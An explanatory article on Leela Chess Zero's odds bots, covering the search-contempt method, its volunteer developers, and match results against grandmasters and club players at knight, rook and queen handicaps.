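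Joshi's notes on the code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, suggest a limit of 28 for queen odds. Suppose Leela considers a trap to which there are three plausible replies, and the frozen counts are 18, 8 and 2. After the first reply Leela would score 50% on average, after the second 40%, and after the third, which refutes the trap, 2%. The value of the trap is

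(18 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.02) / 28 = 0.44

Suppose the alternative is a solid move worth 10%. Leela sets the trap, and would still set it after 20,000 nodes, because the refutation never gets more than 2 visits in 28. With PUCT, Leela would also set the trap after 28 visits, but by 20,000 nearly all visits would go to the refutation, the trap would be worth little more than 2%, and Leela would play the solid move.

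The calculation has the same form as the one for a move's practical value, but it uses the frozen visit counts in place of the probability of each reply. Because the policy determines most of the first few visits, the counts approximate those probabilities much better when the policy for the opponent's side predicts human moves. Search contempt therefore relies heavily on the odds nets.

Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

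| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, Leela did best at 800 nodes and lost most of the gain by 20,000, but with search contempt it kept improving. If these percentages are scores, with draws counted as half a win, the two columns differ by about 160 rating points at 800 nodes, and their best results differ by about 365. Joshi doesn't identify the opponent or give the number of games, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern. The pattern fits what Kaufman had found in his own tests.

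The four main odds bots switched to search contempt on 26 or 27 February 2025. Kaufman (2025), in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, reported a substantial improvement against other bots at all four handicaps, but the effect against humans was not yet known. Joshi later put the gain against humans online at about 150 points. That is less than half the largest gap in the table, but still large for a change that required no new training.

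### Repairs and new nets

A low limit can make Leela gamble when it shouldn't. Joshi gives an example from a game that Leela played against itself at even material, with the limit set to 5. A quiet rook move would have kept the position level. Leela pushed a pawn instead, because the net scored the resulting position at 0.004, about even, on the scale from −1 to 1. A longer search scored it at −0.82, close to lost. Joshi considers such errors useful in training because they expose positions that the net misjudges. For an odds bot, they matter once the human has given back the advantage, because a mistake can then turn a sound position into a lost one.

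Several later changes reduced this risk. Lucario6607 describes splitting the node budget between regular PUCT and sampling from the frozen replies. Regular PUCT prevents most of the blunders caused by a low node limit, and the share given to sampling increases as the search goes on. Another volunteer, Borg, implemented Kaufman's suggestion to let Leela search more nodes once its position is no longer objectively lost. A third, Menkib, connected the bots to endgame tablebases, which hold the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left.

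The original fault hasn't completely gone away. Lucario6607 says the search still "eventually refutes itself and stops trying for tricks", although Joshi's table showed no decline up to 20,000 nodes. One idea is to let the human-like net run its own small search on each of its turns, without access to what Leela's search has found. Researchers used this kind of search to attack KataGo, a leading Go engine.

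The bots also occasionally blunder for no apparent reason. In August 2025 Pablo Restrepo, who has played thousands of games against them, posted a one-minute game at queen odds in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025) and asked why Leela had moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could take it. Kaufman replied that the team had seen such moves on rare occasions and didn't know whether the cause was a bug in search contempt, another bug or the neural network. Testing won't catch a fault that appears in perhaps one game in a thousand, and the team usually can't reproduce the move.

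Progress with new nets has been uneven. In 2025 the trainers made a net for rook odds, but it was no better at that handicap than the existing one. Kaufman reports in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* that it was about a hundred points stronger than the previous choice at handicaps such as two knights or rook and knight, at least against human-like bots. In December 2025 the rook-odds bot still used a net from a year earlier, and Leela Chess Zero credited the bot's recent progress to the search. At queen odds, a larger net introduced that month gained about 50 points in tests against bots.

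### Volunteers and two home computers

The project began when Naphthalin, a Leela developer, suggested that contempt would be useful in odds games, and Kaufman offered to help. The programming and training are now a joint effort, independent of the main Leela project but using its engine and nets. Most of the people involved are known only by their usernames.

| In use from | Change | Main contributors |
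|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Contempt | Naphthalin |
| Autumn 2024 | Net for knight odds, later for knight and rook odds | marcus98 |
| November 2024 | Net for queen odds | Noah |
| February 2025 | Search contempt | Ameya Joshi |
| July 2025 | New net for queen odds | naca fox, Lucario6607 |
| Later in 2025 | Variable search contempt | Lucario6607 |
| Late 2025 | More nodes when no longer lost | Borg |

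Kaufman describes his own part as choosing nets, tuning settings, writing the opening book (a set of prepared first moves) and generating some of the training games. He also runs the bots at home. The first one ran on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card (Kaufman, 2023, *LeelaKnightOdds*). In 2025 he moved the knight-odds and rook-odds bots to a newer RTX 5090, which let them search 50% more nodes in about the same time. By March 2026 the newer card was handling up to 22 games at once and the older one up to eight. Leela took one to two seconds a move in that month's queen-for-knight challenge, according to Leela Chess Zero.

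### What the games look like

Leela's most consistent habit is avoiding even trades. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, explains that it is better to be down 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. Leela is one unit behind in both cases, but the opponent has 12.5% more material at 9 to 8 and 25% more at 5 to 4.

Leela also plays for blocked positions in which it is hard to make progress without giving material back. The same approach hurt Rybka, but Leela keeps its pieces ready for when the human opens the position in the wrong way. The pawn structures are often ones that people rarely see. Lichess shows several, with nicknames such as the "Hungry Hungry Hippo", and argues that players have no experience to guide them in these positions.

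The games are long. In the queen-for-knight challenge, players who beat Leela needed more than 70 moves on average. A regular opponent who posts as M Ansari says that in the last seconds the bot produces a stream of moves that need accurate calculation, and that he often fell for stalemate tricks in winning endgames. (Stalemate is a draw because the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move.)

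Leela's odds bots take no account of the clock or of who the opponent is, according to a comment posted under Kaufman's name. Another member quoted it after Blass (2025), in *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way*, asked whether the bots adapt to the time control. According to the comment, the bot assumes a fixed level of opponent for each handicap, which at queen odds might correspond to a grandmaster in bullet, an international master in blitz or a FIDE master in rapid. Kaufman thinks separate nets for each time control are possible in theory but not worth the work. Blass worried that an improvement at one speed could make the bot worse at another.

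Leela typically wins gradually. In Jerusalem, according to Leela Chess Zero, Leela kept reducing its disadvantage until one serious error by the human made the game close, and then usually won as the human made further small errors. The decisive mistakes were mostly oversights in complicated positions that a master could have handled with enough time. The humans who won did so by simplifying into a winning endgame.

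When the opening goes badly, Leela often accepts a draw by repetition, which a player can claim when the same position occurs three times. Leela estimates its score against an assumed opponent, and if the estimate is below 50%, a draw is an improvement. Against a player weaker than the assumed one, the estimate is too pessimistic and Leela gives away half a point. In an extreme case in July 2025, Restrepo drew three games by blocking the position with his pawns. In one of them, a blitz game at rook odds, he spent most of the last 60 moves shuffling his king between two squares, while Leela shuffled its own pieces and never broke through.

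Open positions are another weak point. A player writing on Lichess looked for sharp, old-fashioned gambits that open the position quickly, and considered Leela's approach risky in them. Anyone patient enough could find a decisive line by trial and error.

### Tricks for people, or good chess?

Regular users disagree about whether the bots' methods would work against non-human opponents. M Ansari argued in July 2025 that the bot plays the trickiest move instead of the strongest, which works very well against people and "probably not so well" against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that it makes sense to avoid even trades against any opponent. He said that the odds bots did far better than any normal engine in tests against bots trained on human games. He also said that a bot equal to a 2500 human in ordinary chess does about as well at odds as the human would. He thought the advantage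 was probably smaller against traditional engines but still clear.

Kaufman (2025) had already argued, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, that a lost position has no strongest move, unless "strongest" means the move that delays checkmate longest. Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that engines with an evaluation function would still pick one out. Kaufman answered that their evaluations are opinions, and often worthless, because few evaluation functions are designed for a player who is a queen down. Whittington replied that an evaluation doesn't have to be accurate to rank the moves, and that even one that only counts material can do it, so there is always a best move. He is right that a ranking always exists, but in a lost position it only helps if it reflects how a real opponent is likely to go wrong.

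Kaufman's tests don't fully answer M Ansari, because bots trained on human games tend to make human mistakes. A better test would use a weak engine that has never seen a human game, and Kaufman gave no figures for one. His argument about trades applies to any opponent that makes mistakes, but the unfamiliar pawn structures and predicted human replies should matter less against an engine that errs in other ways. Kaufman describes Leela's odds bots as optimised against strong humans and engines weak enough that they can beat or draw with them at the odds. He has also suggested that Stockfish might be even better at odds with a suitable net, which nobody had trained as of January 2025.

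## What happened when strong players took a knight or a rook?

Between March 2024 and November 2025, masters and grandmasters tested Leela at each stage of this work. Leela lost two of the matches below, both at knight odds. In one, the contempt setting was its only adjustment for odds play, and in the other, its opponent had an hour for each game. The table lists Leela's score first and includes FIDE ratings where the Leela team published them.

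| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time control | Version of Leela | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara (2688) | Knight | 5'+3", 3'+2" and 3'+1" | Contempt only | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15'+10" | First odds net | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang (2687) | Knight | 10'+5" at first, mostly 3'+2" | Odds net | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin (2473) | Knight | 60'+30" | Odds net | 3½–4½ |
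| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3'+2" | Odds net, more nodes | 8½–½ |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3'+2" | Odds net, search contempt | 14–2 |
| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3'+2" | The same, faster graphics card | 9½–4½ |
| February to December 2025 | Top-50 grandmasters (average 2714) | Rook | Mostly 3'+2" | Odds net, search contempt | 44½–14½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem (average 2166) | Rook | 90'+30" | Odds net, search contempt | 22–9 |

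### Navara and the first version

In the month before LeelaKnightOdds played the Czech grandmaster David Navara, it scored 92% on Lichess without its b1 knight (1034½ out of 1123) and 97% without its g1 knight (237½ out of 245), according to Sadler (2024) in *GM David Navara*. Its opponents had average ratings of 2389 and 2306, respectively. But these were online ratings, and more than nine in ten of the games were bullet or blitz.

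On 30 March 2024 Navara won six games, drew two and lost two. Leela ran on four RTX 4090 cards, so weak hardware doesn't explain the result. To prepare, Navara had played through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand, because his chess software couldn't handle the unusual starting position, and had worked out solid setups that he used in every game. He also set himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses, and watch the clock.

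The early games were so one-sided that Navara made the match harder for himself by shortening the time control. He won the first two games at 5'+3" (five minutes plus three seconds per move), then switched to 3'+2" and later to 3'+1". According to Leela Chess Zero, he scored four wins, a draw and a loss at 3'+2". That leaves a draw and a loss at 3'+1". In one of those games, he ran out of time while trying to win with his extra piece.

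Leela won for the first time in the fourth game. Navara, playing Black, hadn't managed to open up or settle the position as he had in the earlier games. By move 39 he was still clearly winning, and Sadler judged that his advantage hadn't shrunk at all, but he had very little time left. Leela then pushed a pawn in the centre. Navara took it, Leela checked with a rook, and after the king moved, Leela put its other rook behind the first on the same column. Navara was still winning, but now had to play very precisely.

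Navara's losing mistake was apparently his offer to trade a pair of rooks, though such a trade is normally sensible for a player who is a piece up. Leela took the rook, Navara recaptured with a knight, and Leela advanced a pawn to g6 with check. Navara's king stepped back to the last row, and the pawn kept it there. Leela then recaptured in the centre with a pawn from c4. This opened a bishop's line to Navara's other knight, which stood unprotected on a6, so he lost his extra piece.

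Navara was still ahead on material at that point, with two extra pawns, but his king was trapped. A few moves later Leela's other bishop pinned his last knight against the king, and Leela won the knight too. Navara's king ended up in the corner, Leela's king advanced all the way up the board, and on move 63 mate was unavoidable.

Sadler counts perhaps one outright blunder by Navara in the whole match, a bishop left hanging in game 8, and Navara still drew that game. Navara lost game 4 because he had to find several exact moves in a row with almost no time left. Leela gained nothing when he had control, as in the last game, where he blocked every pawn advance that might have opened the position and played faster than Leela.

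Ten fast games are only a rough measure of the first version, and it's hard to say how much of the 7–3 score came from preparation. Navara hadn't known what to expect, since he had won some training games and lost others.

### The odds net against grandmasters

The team first tested its new knight-odds net under a separate Lichess account, where it played 18 games against Lenderman, an American grandmaster. Marcogio9 reports that it won 14, drew two and lost two. The time control was 15'+10", the same as in Komodo Dragon's three matches with grandmasters, so the two engines can be compared. Dragon had scored a third of the points, and Leela scored five sixths. By the Elo formula, Dragon performed 120 points below its opponents and Leela 280 points above Lenderman, a difference of about 400 points.

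The comparison assumes that Lenderman was as hard to beat as Dragon's opponents. Marcogio9 calls the match unofficial and doesn't mention a prize or preparation. At the time, no engine had won an official knight-odds match against a grandmaster at that speed, so the team looked for a strong opponent and found Liang, rated 2687, who had recently tied for second in the US championship.

Kaufman announced the terms beforehand. The first player to win six games would win the match, and Leela would play without its b1 knight and its g1 knight in alternate games. The time control would start at 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, and Liang could ask to change it after every two games. A day earlier, the team had installed a new net trained for both knight and rook odds. Leela won the match with six wins, seven draws and one loss.

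All six of Liang's losses in the 9½–4½ match came at 3'+2", where he also drew four games and won none. He won one of the other four games and drew three. If those four were all played at the starting time control, he was ahead 2½–1½ in rapid and lost the match in blitz.

Other evidence from the time fits this. Kaufman had written that the closest anyone had come to an even score was 4½–5½, by an anonymous Israeli grandmaster. Blass looked up the games and found that one of the losses was played at three minutes plus two seconds a move. The other nine games, at 15 minutes plus five seconds a move, were tied 4½–4½. So a grandmaster with 15 minutes could already score evenly against the new bot, at least over nine games.

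Liang's ten blitz games are also the best available measure of how much strength the odds net added to contempt, because his rating was only one point below Navara's. At 3'+2", Leela had scored 1½ out of 6 against Navara, and it scored 8 out of 10 against Liang, a gain of about 430 rating points. That is close to the figure from the Lenderman match, but with samples this small the agreement may be luck, and Navara had studied Leela unusually well. Leela Chess Zero reports that other leading grandmasters tried the bot at 3'+2" after the match and did about as badly as Liang.

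### Benjamin's hour

The team concluded that even strong players now needed longer time controls to compete at knight odds. Benjamin, who had played Rybka with an extra pawn in 2007, agreed to eight games at 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move in January 2025. He was 60 and rated 2473, down from a peak of 2620. As far as Kaufman knew, no engine had ever given knight odds to a grandmaster, or even an international master, at a time control slower than rapid.

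The planned time control was originally 90'+30". Benjamin said he wouldn't do any worse with an hour, since many moves win when you are a knight up and most of the time goes into checking that you haven't overlooked something. Blass objected that 60'+30" wasn't quite classical chess, and Kaufman conceded that "standard" might be a better word. Lichess counts 60'+30" as classical, but it was half an hour short of FIDE's usual minimum for a player of Benjamin's rating.

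Benjamin had played 77 practice games against the same bot at 10 minutes plus 3 seconds per move. He lost 62, drew 14 and won one, in 129 moves. Kaufman warned that time pressure had decided many of these games, so they didn't predict much about the match.

Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third. The team then raised Leela's node limit by half, and Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew four. Benjamin led 4–3 before the last game and reached a winning endgame in it, but the game ended in what Kaufman called a "miracle draw", so he won the match 4½–3½. His one-point margin came from the games in which Leela played without its b1 knight, as the score was level in those without the g1 knight.

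Benjamin scored 10% against the bot in practice and 56% in the match, where he had roughly seven times as much time to think. In rating terms, he went from about 370 points below the bot to about 45 above it.

A one-point margin over eight games is weak evidence of who was stronger, and the team changed the engine after the third game. Kaufman acknowledged that Leela's recovery might have been a coincidence. Benjamin, rated 2473, had more experience against engines than almost anyone, and Kaufman thought him a tougher opponent than a randomly chosen player rated 2500. Leela played at bullet speed throughout while handling up to a dozen other games on the same graphics card, but this probably didn't affect the quality of its moves because the node limit was fixed in advance.

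### Blitz against the world's best

The new node limit applied to everyone who played the bot, and after the change it rarely lost fast games. The day after the Benjamin match, Caruana, then second on FIDE's rating list, played it nine times at 3'+2" and scored half a point. By 30 January, Kaufman counted two losses for the bot in nearly 1,700 games since the change, excluding three it lost on time because of crashes or reboots. One of the two was to a strong grandmaster who needed almost forty blitz games to win one. Against opponents with Lichess blitz ratings between 2600 and 2800, the bot had scored 137½ out of 140 at 3'+2".

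Wirig beat Komodo Dragon 6–3 at knight odds in 2021. At the end of January 2025 Vincent Lejeune, a member of the computer-chess forum, challenged him to beat Leela, and wrote in Kaufman's thread on the Benjamin match that Wirig had played 169 games against it without a win. Those games were much faster (3'+0" and 1'+1") than the Dragon match (15'+10"), and Kaufman expected Wirig to win an occasional rapid game. Blass had also found a player rated well below 2600 on Lichess who beat the Leela bot twice at 15'+10", shortly before its node limit was raised.

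Nakamura took on the knight bot in May 2025, after the switch to search contempt. According to Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, he planned to play three games at 3'+2". He won the first, lost the next two and decided to continue until he won again, but after 16 games he still had only one win, with two draws and 13 losses, including ten in a row. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) notes that two points out of 16 against a top engine would be an achievement on equal terms, but Nakamura, the world number two, had an extra knight.

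Nakamura's conditions weren't ideal. He was talking as he played, hadn't prepared any openings, and only played games in which the g1 knight was missing, which seems to be the harder version for the human. Kaufman thought preparation and silence would have helped somewhat, but pointed out that Nakamura regularly wins Titled Tuesday, a weekly online blitz tournament, while talking. His 12.5% was much better than the 4% that his peers in the world's top 50 had scored in 80 games against the same version. They had no wins, so they must have had about six draws.

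Whittington found the result "hardly surprising" for blitz and said a longer time control would be different. Kaufman agreed. Nobody in the Caruana games or the Nakamura match had more than a few minutes a game, so those results don't contradict what Benjamin showed.

### A rook down

Before Nakamura tried the rook bot, opinions differed about how strong it was. In December 2024 Kaufman said that only strong grandmasters playing rapid could score 50% at knight or rook odds. Blass found it hard to believe that an FM or IM couldn't beat the rook bot at 15'+10". He went through about three weeks of its games and listed 16 accounts that had won at least once. Some had modest Lichess ratings, and several of their wins came at 15'+10" or with a ten-second increment. The list mostly leaves out how often the accounts lost. One player on it, rated 2502, had won one game at 3'+2", drawn six and lost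 44. Marco Giorgio, one of the developers, guessed that IMs would score about 50% at 15'+10" but that people scored only about 10% in blitz, which most of them played.

Nakamura's match at the end of June 2025 was blitz again, with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. Kaufman reports seven wins for Leela, two for Nakamura and five draws. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more and was surprised to lose. He had White in eight of the 14 games, an advantage that players receiving odds don't usually get. Leela was running on a faster graphics card than in May, but Kaufman thought this helped only modestly. Nakamura said the losses had put him "on tilt", meaning frustration was affecting his play, yet both of his wins came near the end.

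His score rose from 12.5% with an extra knight to 32% with an extra rook, a gain of about 210 rating points. Some of that gain came from moving first. By Leela Chess Zero's estimate, having White instead of Black is worth about 100 points in odds games. He had White in just over half of the rook games, which should account for nearly 60 points. That leaves about 150 points for the difference between a knight and a rook.

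In practice games at 10'+3", Benjamin scored 10% at knight odds, 28% at rook odds, and 43% at rook odds when he also had White. The step from knight to rook was again worth about 210 rating points, and having the first move added about 115. Kaufman concluded from Nakamura's two matches that a rook is a larger handicap than a knight, but by less than many people thought.

M Ansari, the forum regular, suggested that an extra rook is so hard to use because losing a piece to a trick leaves the human only slightly ahead against a full-strength engine. A player with an extra queen could make the same mistake and still have a large advantage.

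Between its switch to search contempt and December 2025, the rook bot played 59 blitz games against grandmasters whom the Leela Chess Zero team could identify as members of the world's top 50. It won 39, drew 11 and lost nine. The team gives the average rating of these opponents as 2714 and Leela's performance rating as 2909. The performance rating is correct, since a score of 44½ out of 59, or 75%, corresponds to a gap of 195 points. If the total includes Nakamura's 14 games, which is consistent with the dates, he scored 32% and the other top-50 players scored 22%. These were casual games in which the players chose when to start and stop, and a few players may account for many of them.

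Percentage scores depend partly on whether a player is trying to win, so they are an imperfect measure of strength. In the days after Nakamura's match, Pablo Restrepo, the amateur who blocks the position with pawns, also played 14 games at rook odds and 3'+2", 11 of them with White. He lost nine and drew five, scoring 2½ points compared with Nakamura's 4½. Restrepo, whose Lichess rating was then 2082, is a far weaker player than Nakamura, but he was content to draw and knew how to get draws against Leela, while Nakamura was trying to win.

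### Jerusalem

The strictest test at rook odds took place on 29 November 2025 at a chess club in Jerusalem. Blass organised it and paid part of the costs, as he had for an earlier event in which Komodo gave knight odds. Nineteen people played two games each, with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move, and won prize money for every win and draw. They sat together in the club, which ruled out secret use of an engine. They mostly moved the pieces on real boards and entered each move on Lichess when they were ready. Leela played at blitz speed on Kaufman's two home computers, with up to 12 rook-odds games going at once.

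In the first round, 17 players had an extra rook and the other two, who had lower ratings, had two extra knights. The rook-odds players had ratings from 1900 to 2463 (IM Yannay Ben Ari) and included two IMs, three FMs and four players with national master titles. In the second round, the players who had won moved to knight odds, one who had lost moved to two-knight odds, and the rest kept the same handicap.

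| Handicap | Games | Leela won | Drawn | Human won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook, titled players | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Rook, untitled players | 14 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Rook, total | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| Two knights | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Knight | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kaufman remarked that Leela's performance rating of 2321 at rook odds unofficially earns it the title of FIDE master. Given the mix of wins, draws and losses, chance alone could easily have moved the score several points either way, and a rough 95% range for the performance rating is about 2220 to 2460. Twelve of the 17 rook-odds players were between 12 and 23 years old. Young players often improve faster than their ratings rise, so the field was probably stronger than its 2166 rating, and Leela's true performance was probably higher too.

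In one of the eight draws, a player was about to force a repetition when he entered the wrong move on Lichess, and the organisers ruled the game a draw.

Leela performed at 2417, which is IM level, against the nine titled players, but at only about 2210 against the untitled ones, whose ratings must have averaged about 2020. Kaufman attributes such gaps to Leela's early draws by repetition, which he thinks weaker players accept while stronger ones play on. The Jerusalem games don't show that pattern, since the titled players drew 29% of their games and the untitled ones 21%. The titled players played 17 games and the untitled ones 14, so the whole difference could be chance.

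One of the five human wins at rook odds came down to a queen against a rook, plus a bishop each on opposite colours, and the human had to play for a long time to break Leela's defence.

Kaufman then looked at each player's accuracy score on Lichess, which uses Stockfish to estimate how much each move lowers the player's winning chances and converts the result into a percentage. Nobody in Jerusalem won a game with accuracy below 97%. Some players drew with up to 94%, and some lost with 90–92%. Kaufman concludes that winning with an extra rook requires "near-perfection".

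This goes a little too far, because the measure partly produces the result. A player who starts a rook up and keeps the advantage will have a high accuracy, since Stockfish rates the winning chances as high throughout. A player who loses the same game must have given up the advantage at some point, which lowers the percentage. There were also only a handful of human wins. The figures for the losers are more informative. These players made mostly good moves, had 90 minutes and a prize to play for, and still lost games they had started with an extra rook. Steinitz complained that odds let students get away with many mistakes, but he was assuming a master much weaker than the engine.

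The smaller groups of games are harder to interpret. Two players who had won at rook odds in the first round, the top-rated IM and Y. Gurevich (2081), moved to knight odds and lost. Kaufman thought the engine's win over the IM confirmed that only a strong grandmaster could expect an even score at knight odds in classical chess. One game can't confirm that, although his claim is consistent with Benjamin's narrow win.

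At two-knight odds, Leela won one game, lost one and drew three, for a performance rating of 1743. One draw resulted from a computer crash in a position that was objectively level but probably too hard for the human to hold. Counting it as a win for Leela would raise the rating to 1813. Three of the five games were against players aged 12 or 13, whom Kaufman considers underrated. He suspects that established adults would need a rating of about 2000 to break even.

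In blitz, Leela without a rook scored 75% against grandmasters from the world's top 50, and in Jerusalem it scored 71% against players rated nearly 550 points lower on average. Kaufman suggested that the next match might pit a grandmaster against the bot at knight or rook odds in Fischer Random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start on shuffled squares. In March 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project announced public challenges, again at blitz speed, with handicaps larger than a rook.

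## What happened at queen odds and larger handicaps?

Most games against the odds bots are played at queen odds. When the bots passed a million games in December 2025, Kaufman counted 698,000 at queen odds, 95,000 at rook odds and 89,000 at knight odds. LeelaPieceOdds, the bot that gives two or more pieces, had played 105,000 games, and LeelaQueenForKnight had played 14,000. Very few of these games were part of organised matches. The results at large handicaps therefore come mainly from casual games, in which people chose their own handicap and time control and stopped whenever they liked.

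### Full queen odds

The Leela team first offered queen odds in early 2024, adjusting only the engine's contempt setting. The team estimated the bot's rapid strength at about 1800 on the Lichess scale, so a player slightly above the site's median could break even with an extra queen. By December the bot was using a neural network trained for queen odds, and the team estimated its performance at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time control.

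Search contempt followed at the end of February 2025. According to Kaufman, a survey of the bot's games from March and April at 3'+2" found break-even Lichess blitz ratings of 2767 with Leela as White and 2607 with Leela as Black. The higher figure is nearly a thousand points above the first estimate, but this gap overstates the bot's improvement because the first estimate was for rapid, where people make much better use of an extra queen. Kaufman, a grandmaster aged 78, said in December 2025 that he generally lost to the bot in blitz and won in rapid.

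The 160-point difference between the colours is larger than the 100 or so that the team normally allows for the first move. Kaufman points to the net's training, in which Leela always played White.

A player missing a queen also needs the opponent to reply fairly badly. In April 2025 the search stopped refining the opponent's predicted replies after 40 nodes, which was Kaufman's estimate of what would model a "fair" opponent at this handicap. He thought this limit probably caused the one-move blunders that users sometimes saw right after the opening.

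On 1 April 2025 Kaufman also estimated the FIDE rating a person needed to score more than half against Leela playing White. It was about 2350, the level of a strong FM, at 3'+2" or five minutes without increment, and about 2550 at 1'+1". The 2350 estimate may be too low. In a challenge the following year, a performance of 2860 on the Lichess blitz scale corresponded to 2614 on the FIDE classical scale. The same 246-point difference would convert 2767 on the Lichess scale to about 2520 on the FIDE scale.

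Blass doubted that one rating could mark the break-even point for everybody. He cited an FM rated 2340 who had just won nine games in a row at 2'+3". He suspected that some players below 2200 could score more than half in blitz while some above 2400 could not, because queen odds "is not exactly chess". The individual results from that spring support him. Leela's score comes first:

| Date | Opponent | Time control | Score |
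|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Levy Rozman, IM | 5'+3" | 2–3 |
| March 2025 | Andrey Belozerov, GM (2400) | 3'+2" | 14½–½ |
| March 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura, GM | 1'+0" | 2–2, then lost a tiebreak |
| April 2025 | M Ansari, forum regular | 5 minutes | 4½–½ |

Rozman, the most popular chess streamer, won his match by one point. Belozerov had less time, but Kaufman estimated that he should still have scored about half. Instead he drew one game and lost 14, which corresponds to an advantage of about 585 Elo points for Leela. Kaufman called the result absurd and had no explanation for it.

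Restrepo is an exception in the other direction. The bot's leaderboard estimates how well each person plays at queen odds, after correcting for colour and time control. At the end of March 2025 it ranked him tenth, at 2550, after 840 games. Eight of the top ten were titled players, while Restrepo's ordinary Lichess rating was around 2030. His results come partly from blocking the position to get a draw. In April he held Leela for 182 moves in a one-minute game, and wrote afterwards that at that speed he often had a winning position but no time to win it.

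M Ansari's results show how much the type of engine matters. He won 10–0 at queen odds, with one minute a game, against Lichess's strongest computer level, which runs a variant of Stockfish. He then scored only half a point in five games against the Leela bot, with five minutes a game. Kaufman told him that the Lichess level uses an old version of Stockfish and limits its search depth, so it plays far below full strength. By December M Ansari had played about 1,400 games against Leela and won roughly 20%, many of them at faster time controls.

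People get better with practice. Kaufman says they learn to be careful and to simplify, but he doubts that anyone has found a real system. The bot also improved, and its new neural network of December 2025 made it stronger still.

### One minute per game

An extra queen helps least in bullet games. Without an increment, a person can reach a completely winning position and still lose on time. Kaufman thinks ordinary bullet skill matters most in these games, though odds play may call for somewhat different abilities.

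As of April 2025, the best score against Leela at queen odds was almost 35%, by an IM who plays as wateenellende. This counts only players with at least ten one-minute games against Leela as White. He had scored a little under 40% in his first hundred games, and Kaufman thought the previous record was about 25%. Another player, probably a strong grandmaster, had a Lichess bullet rating above 3200 and scored 20%. That score corresponds to playing about 240 points below the opponent, so Leela performed at around 3450 against him without a queen.

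Nakamura played only a handful of games, in late March. He and Leela alternated colours and finished 2–2. He then gave himself White for a tiebreaker, won it and declared himself the winner of the match. Kaufman later recorded the match as a draw. He also thought the result was weak evidence of how Nakamura would do under the usual terms, because the score was 1–1 in the games where Leela had White, the only colour its net was trained to play. Kaufman guessed from Nakamura's bullet rating that he would score about 40% with Black over a longer series.

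### The queen-for-knight challenge

The team had put much less work into LeelaQueenForKnight, which had no net of its own and used one trained for rook odds. In March 2026 Kaufman offered a $300 prize to attract strong players. To win it, an identified titled player with an established Lichess blitz rating above 2500 had to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive games, all within 16 hours. Leela had White, and the time control was 3'+0", with 2'+1" and 1'+2" as alternatives. The organisers would pay nothing to anyone they suspected of using an engine, but Leela Chess Zero reports that they suspected nobody.

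Several IMs and a grandmaster tried the challenge on the first day. Leela scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong players. Kacper Drozdowski, an IM with a Chess.com blitz rating of 3070, had the best result against it, scoring 8 points in 30 games, as Kaufman reports in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026). The grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan, Max Warmerdam and Jorden van Foreest also failed at these speeds, though van Foreest played only three games.

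Kaufman then allowed 3'+1" (three minutes plus one second per move), and almost everyone switched to it. The extra second matters because beating Leela usually takes many moves, and over 70 moves it adds more than a minute. IMs, grandmasters, and one national master of about IM strength played more than 400 games at this time control, but it took several days before any of them won.

Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won on 18 March. He beat Leela 20–14 despite a losing score on his first day, and credited the many one-minute games he had played against the full queen-odds bot. Felix Xie, an IM, came closest of the others with 25–32. Drozdowski and another IM, Vincent Rothuis, scored around 30% or a little more, and nobody else came close to that.

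The rules required a winning score, which was harder than breaking even. Participants found draws fairly easy to get, since Leela would usually allow a repetition while it was far behind. But draws alone weren't enough, so they had to play for wins, and they often failed to win endgames in which they were only about a piece ahead.

At 3'+1" the bot's performance rating was about 2614 based on its opponents' FIDE classical ratings, 2582 on FIDE blitz, 2860 on Lichess blitz and 3036 on Chess.com blitz. The highest of these figures is more than 450 points above the lowest, though all four describe the same games. At the faster time controls the bot performed more than 100 points better on every scale. The extra second per move can't explain all of this difference, because most people had already practised at the faster speeds before playing at 3'+1".

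Kaufman considers about 2800 a fair Lichess rating for LeelaQueenForKnight in blitz generally, where most people choose 3'+2" or 5'+3". That is only slightly above the 2767 that LeelaQueenOdds had reached a year earlier with a larger handicap, although in December 2024 the team had put the gap between the two handicaps at more than 400 points. The later ratings are probably so close partly because LeelaQueenOdds had a net trained for its handicap and LeelaQueenForKnight did not. If so, a bot's rating at a handicap depends on its net as well as the missing material.

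While the format was still running, Christopher Whittington argued that games should last 30 minutes or an hour, because people make blind errors too easily in bullet and blitz. Kaufman agreed that long games with smaller handicaps are more interesting, but titled players rarely play them for modest prizes, and cheating is harder to detect at slow speeds. He also argued that a strong grandmaster at 3'+1" plays about as well as a random 2200 player at 30'+10", and that a bot's performance will be several hundred points lower at long time controls. If he is right, the 2614 figure is weak evidence of what grandmasters would do with an hour each.

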